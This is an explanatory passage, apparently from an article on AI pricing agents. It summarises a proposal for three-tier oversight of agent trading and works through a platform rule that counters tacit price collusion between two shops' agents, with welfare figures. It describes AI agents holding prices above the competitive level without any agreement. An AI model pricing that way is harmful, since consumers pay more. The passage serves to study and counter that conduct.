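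Tomašev and colleagues also propose three levels of oversight. Automated monitors would enforce simple rules and flag suspicious trades, a second automated system could freeze accounts while it gathers evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. They present no experiments on any of these ideas. They do suggest small supervised pilots, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, which is a sensible way to get some evidence before anyone applies the ideas to a large market.

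### A worked choice for two shops

Suppose the two shops sell through the same online platform, and an official there has found that both agents charge $1.70. Invoices confirm that a unit costs each shop $1, so the competitive price is $1.473. The agents have exchanged no messages, so the harm is a price above the competitive level without an agreement.

The platform can't see the shops' prompts or retrain their models, so it can't use measures that depend on either. Hiding prices from the agents is impractical because customers need to see them, and damages are impractical because the platform would have to audit costs continuously. But the platform controls which shop customers see first, and it already records every price. A rule that gives more exposure to the shop that cuts its price therefore suits both the harm and the platform's powers. To protect customers' choice, the platform could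 list the cheaper shop first without hiding the other, though this would weaken the incentive to undercut.

The official should record these figures for at least eight weeks before the change and eight weeks after it:

- the full price that customers pay, including delivery and other fees;
- sales per visitor;
- each shop's costs;
- complaints and returns, in case the shops save money by lowering quality;
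- the number of shops still trading.

The official also needs a comparison, such as similar products sold by other shops that the rule doesn't yet cover. If the price falls by 19 cents under the rule and by 4 cents elsewhere, the rule accounts for about 15 cents.

With 1,000 potential buyers a day, a price fall from $1.70 to $1.55 is worth about $49,000 a year to buyers. The shops lose about $37,000 of profit, so the net gain is only about $12,600. If the rule costs $20,000 a year to run, it is worthwhile if the aim is to protect consumers, but not if the aim is to maximise the total gain. At a commission of 10%, the platform would lose about $1,700 a year in fees, so it may not adopt the rule unless an authority requires it.

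As a side effect of the rule, the price war could force one shop to close. The other shop's most profitable price would then be about $1.80, and buyers would be roughly $79,000 a year worse off than before the rule, because they would pay more and have less choice. A price below the $1 unit cost for more than a few days is an early warning, and the platform should suspend the rule then, while both shops are still open.
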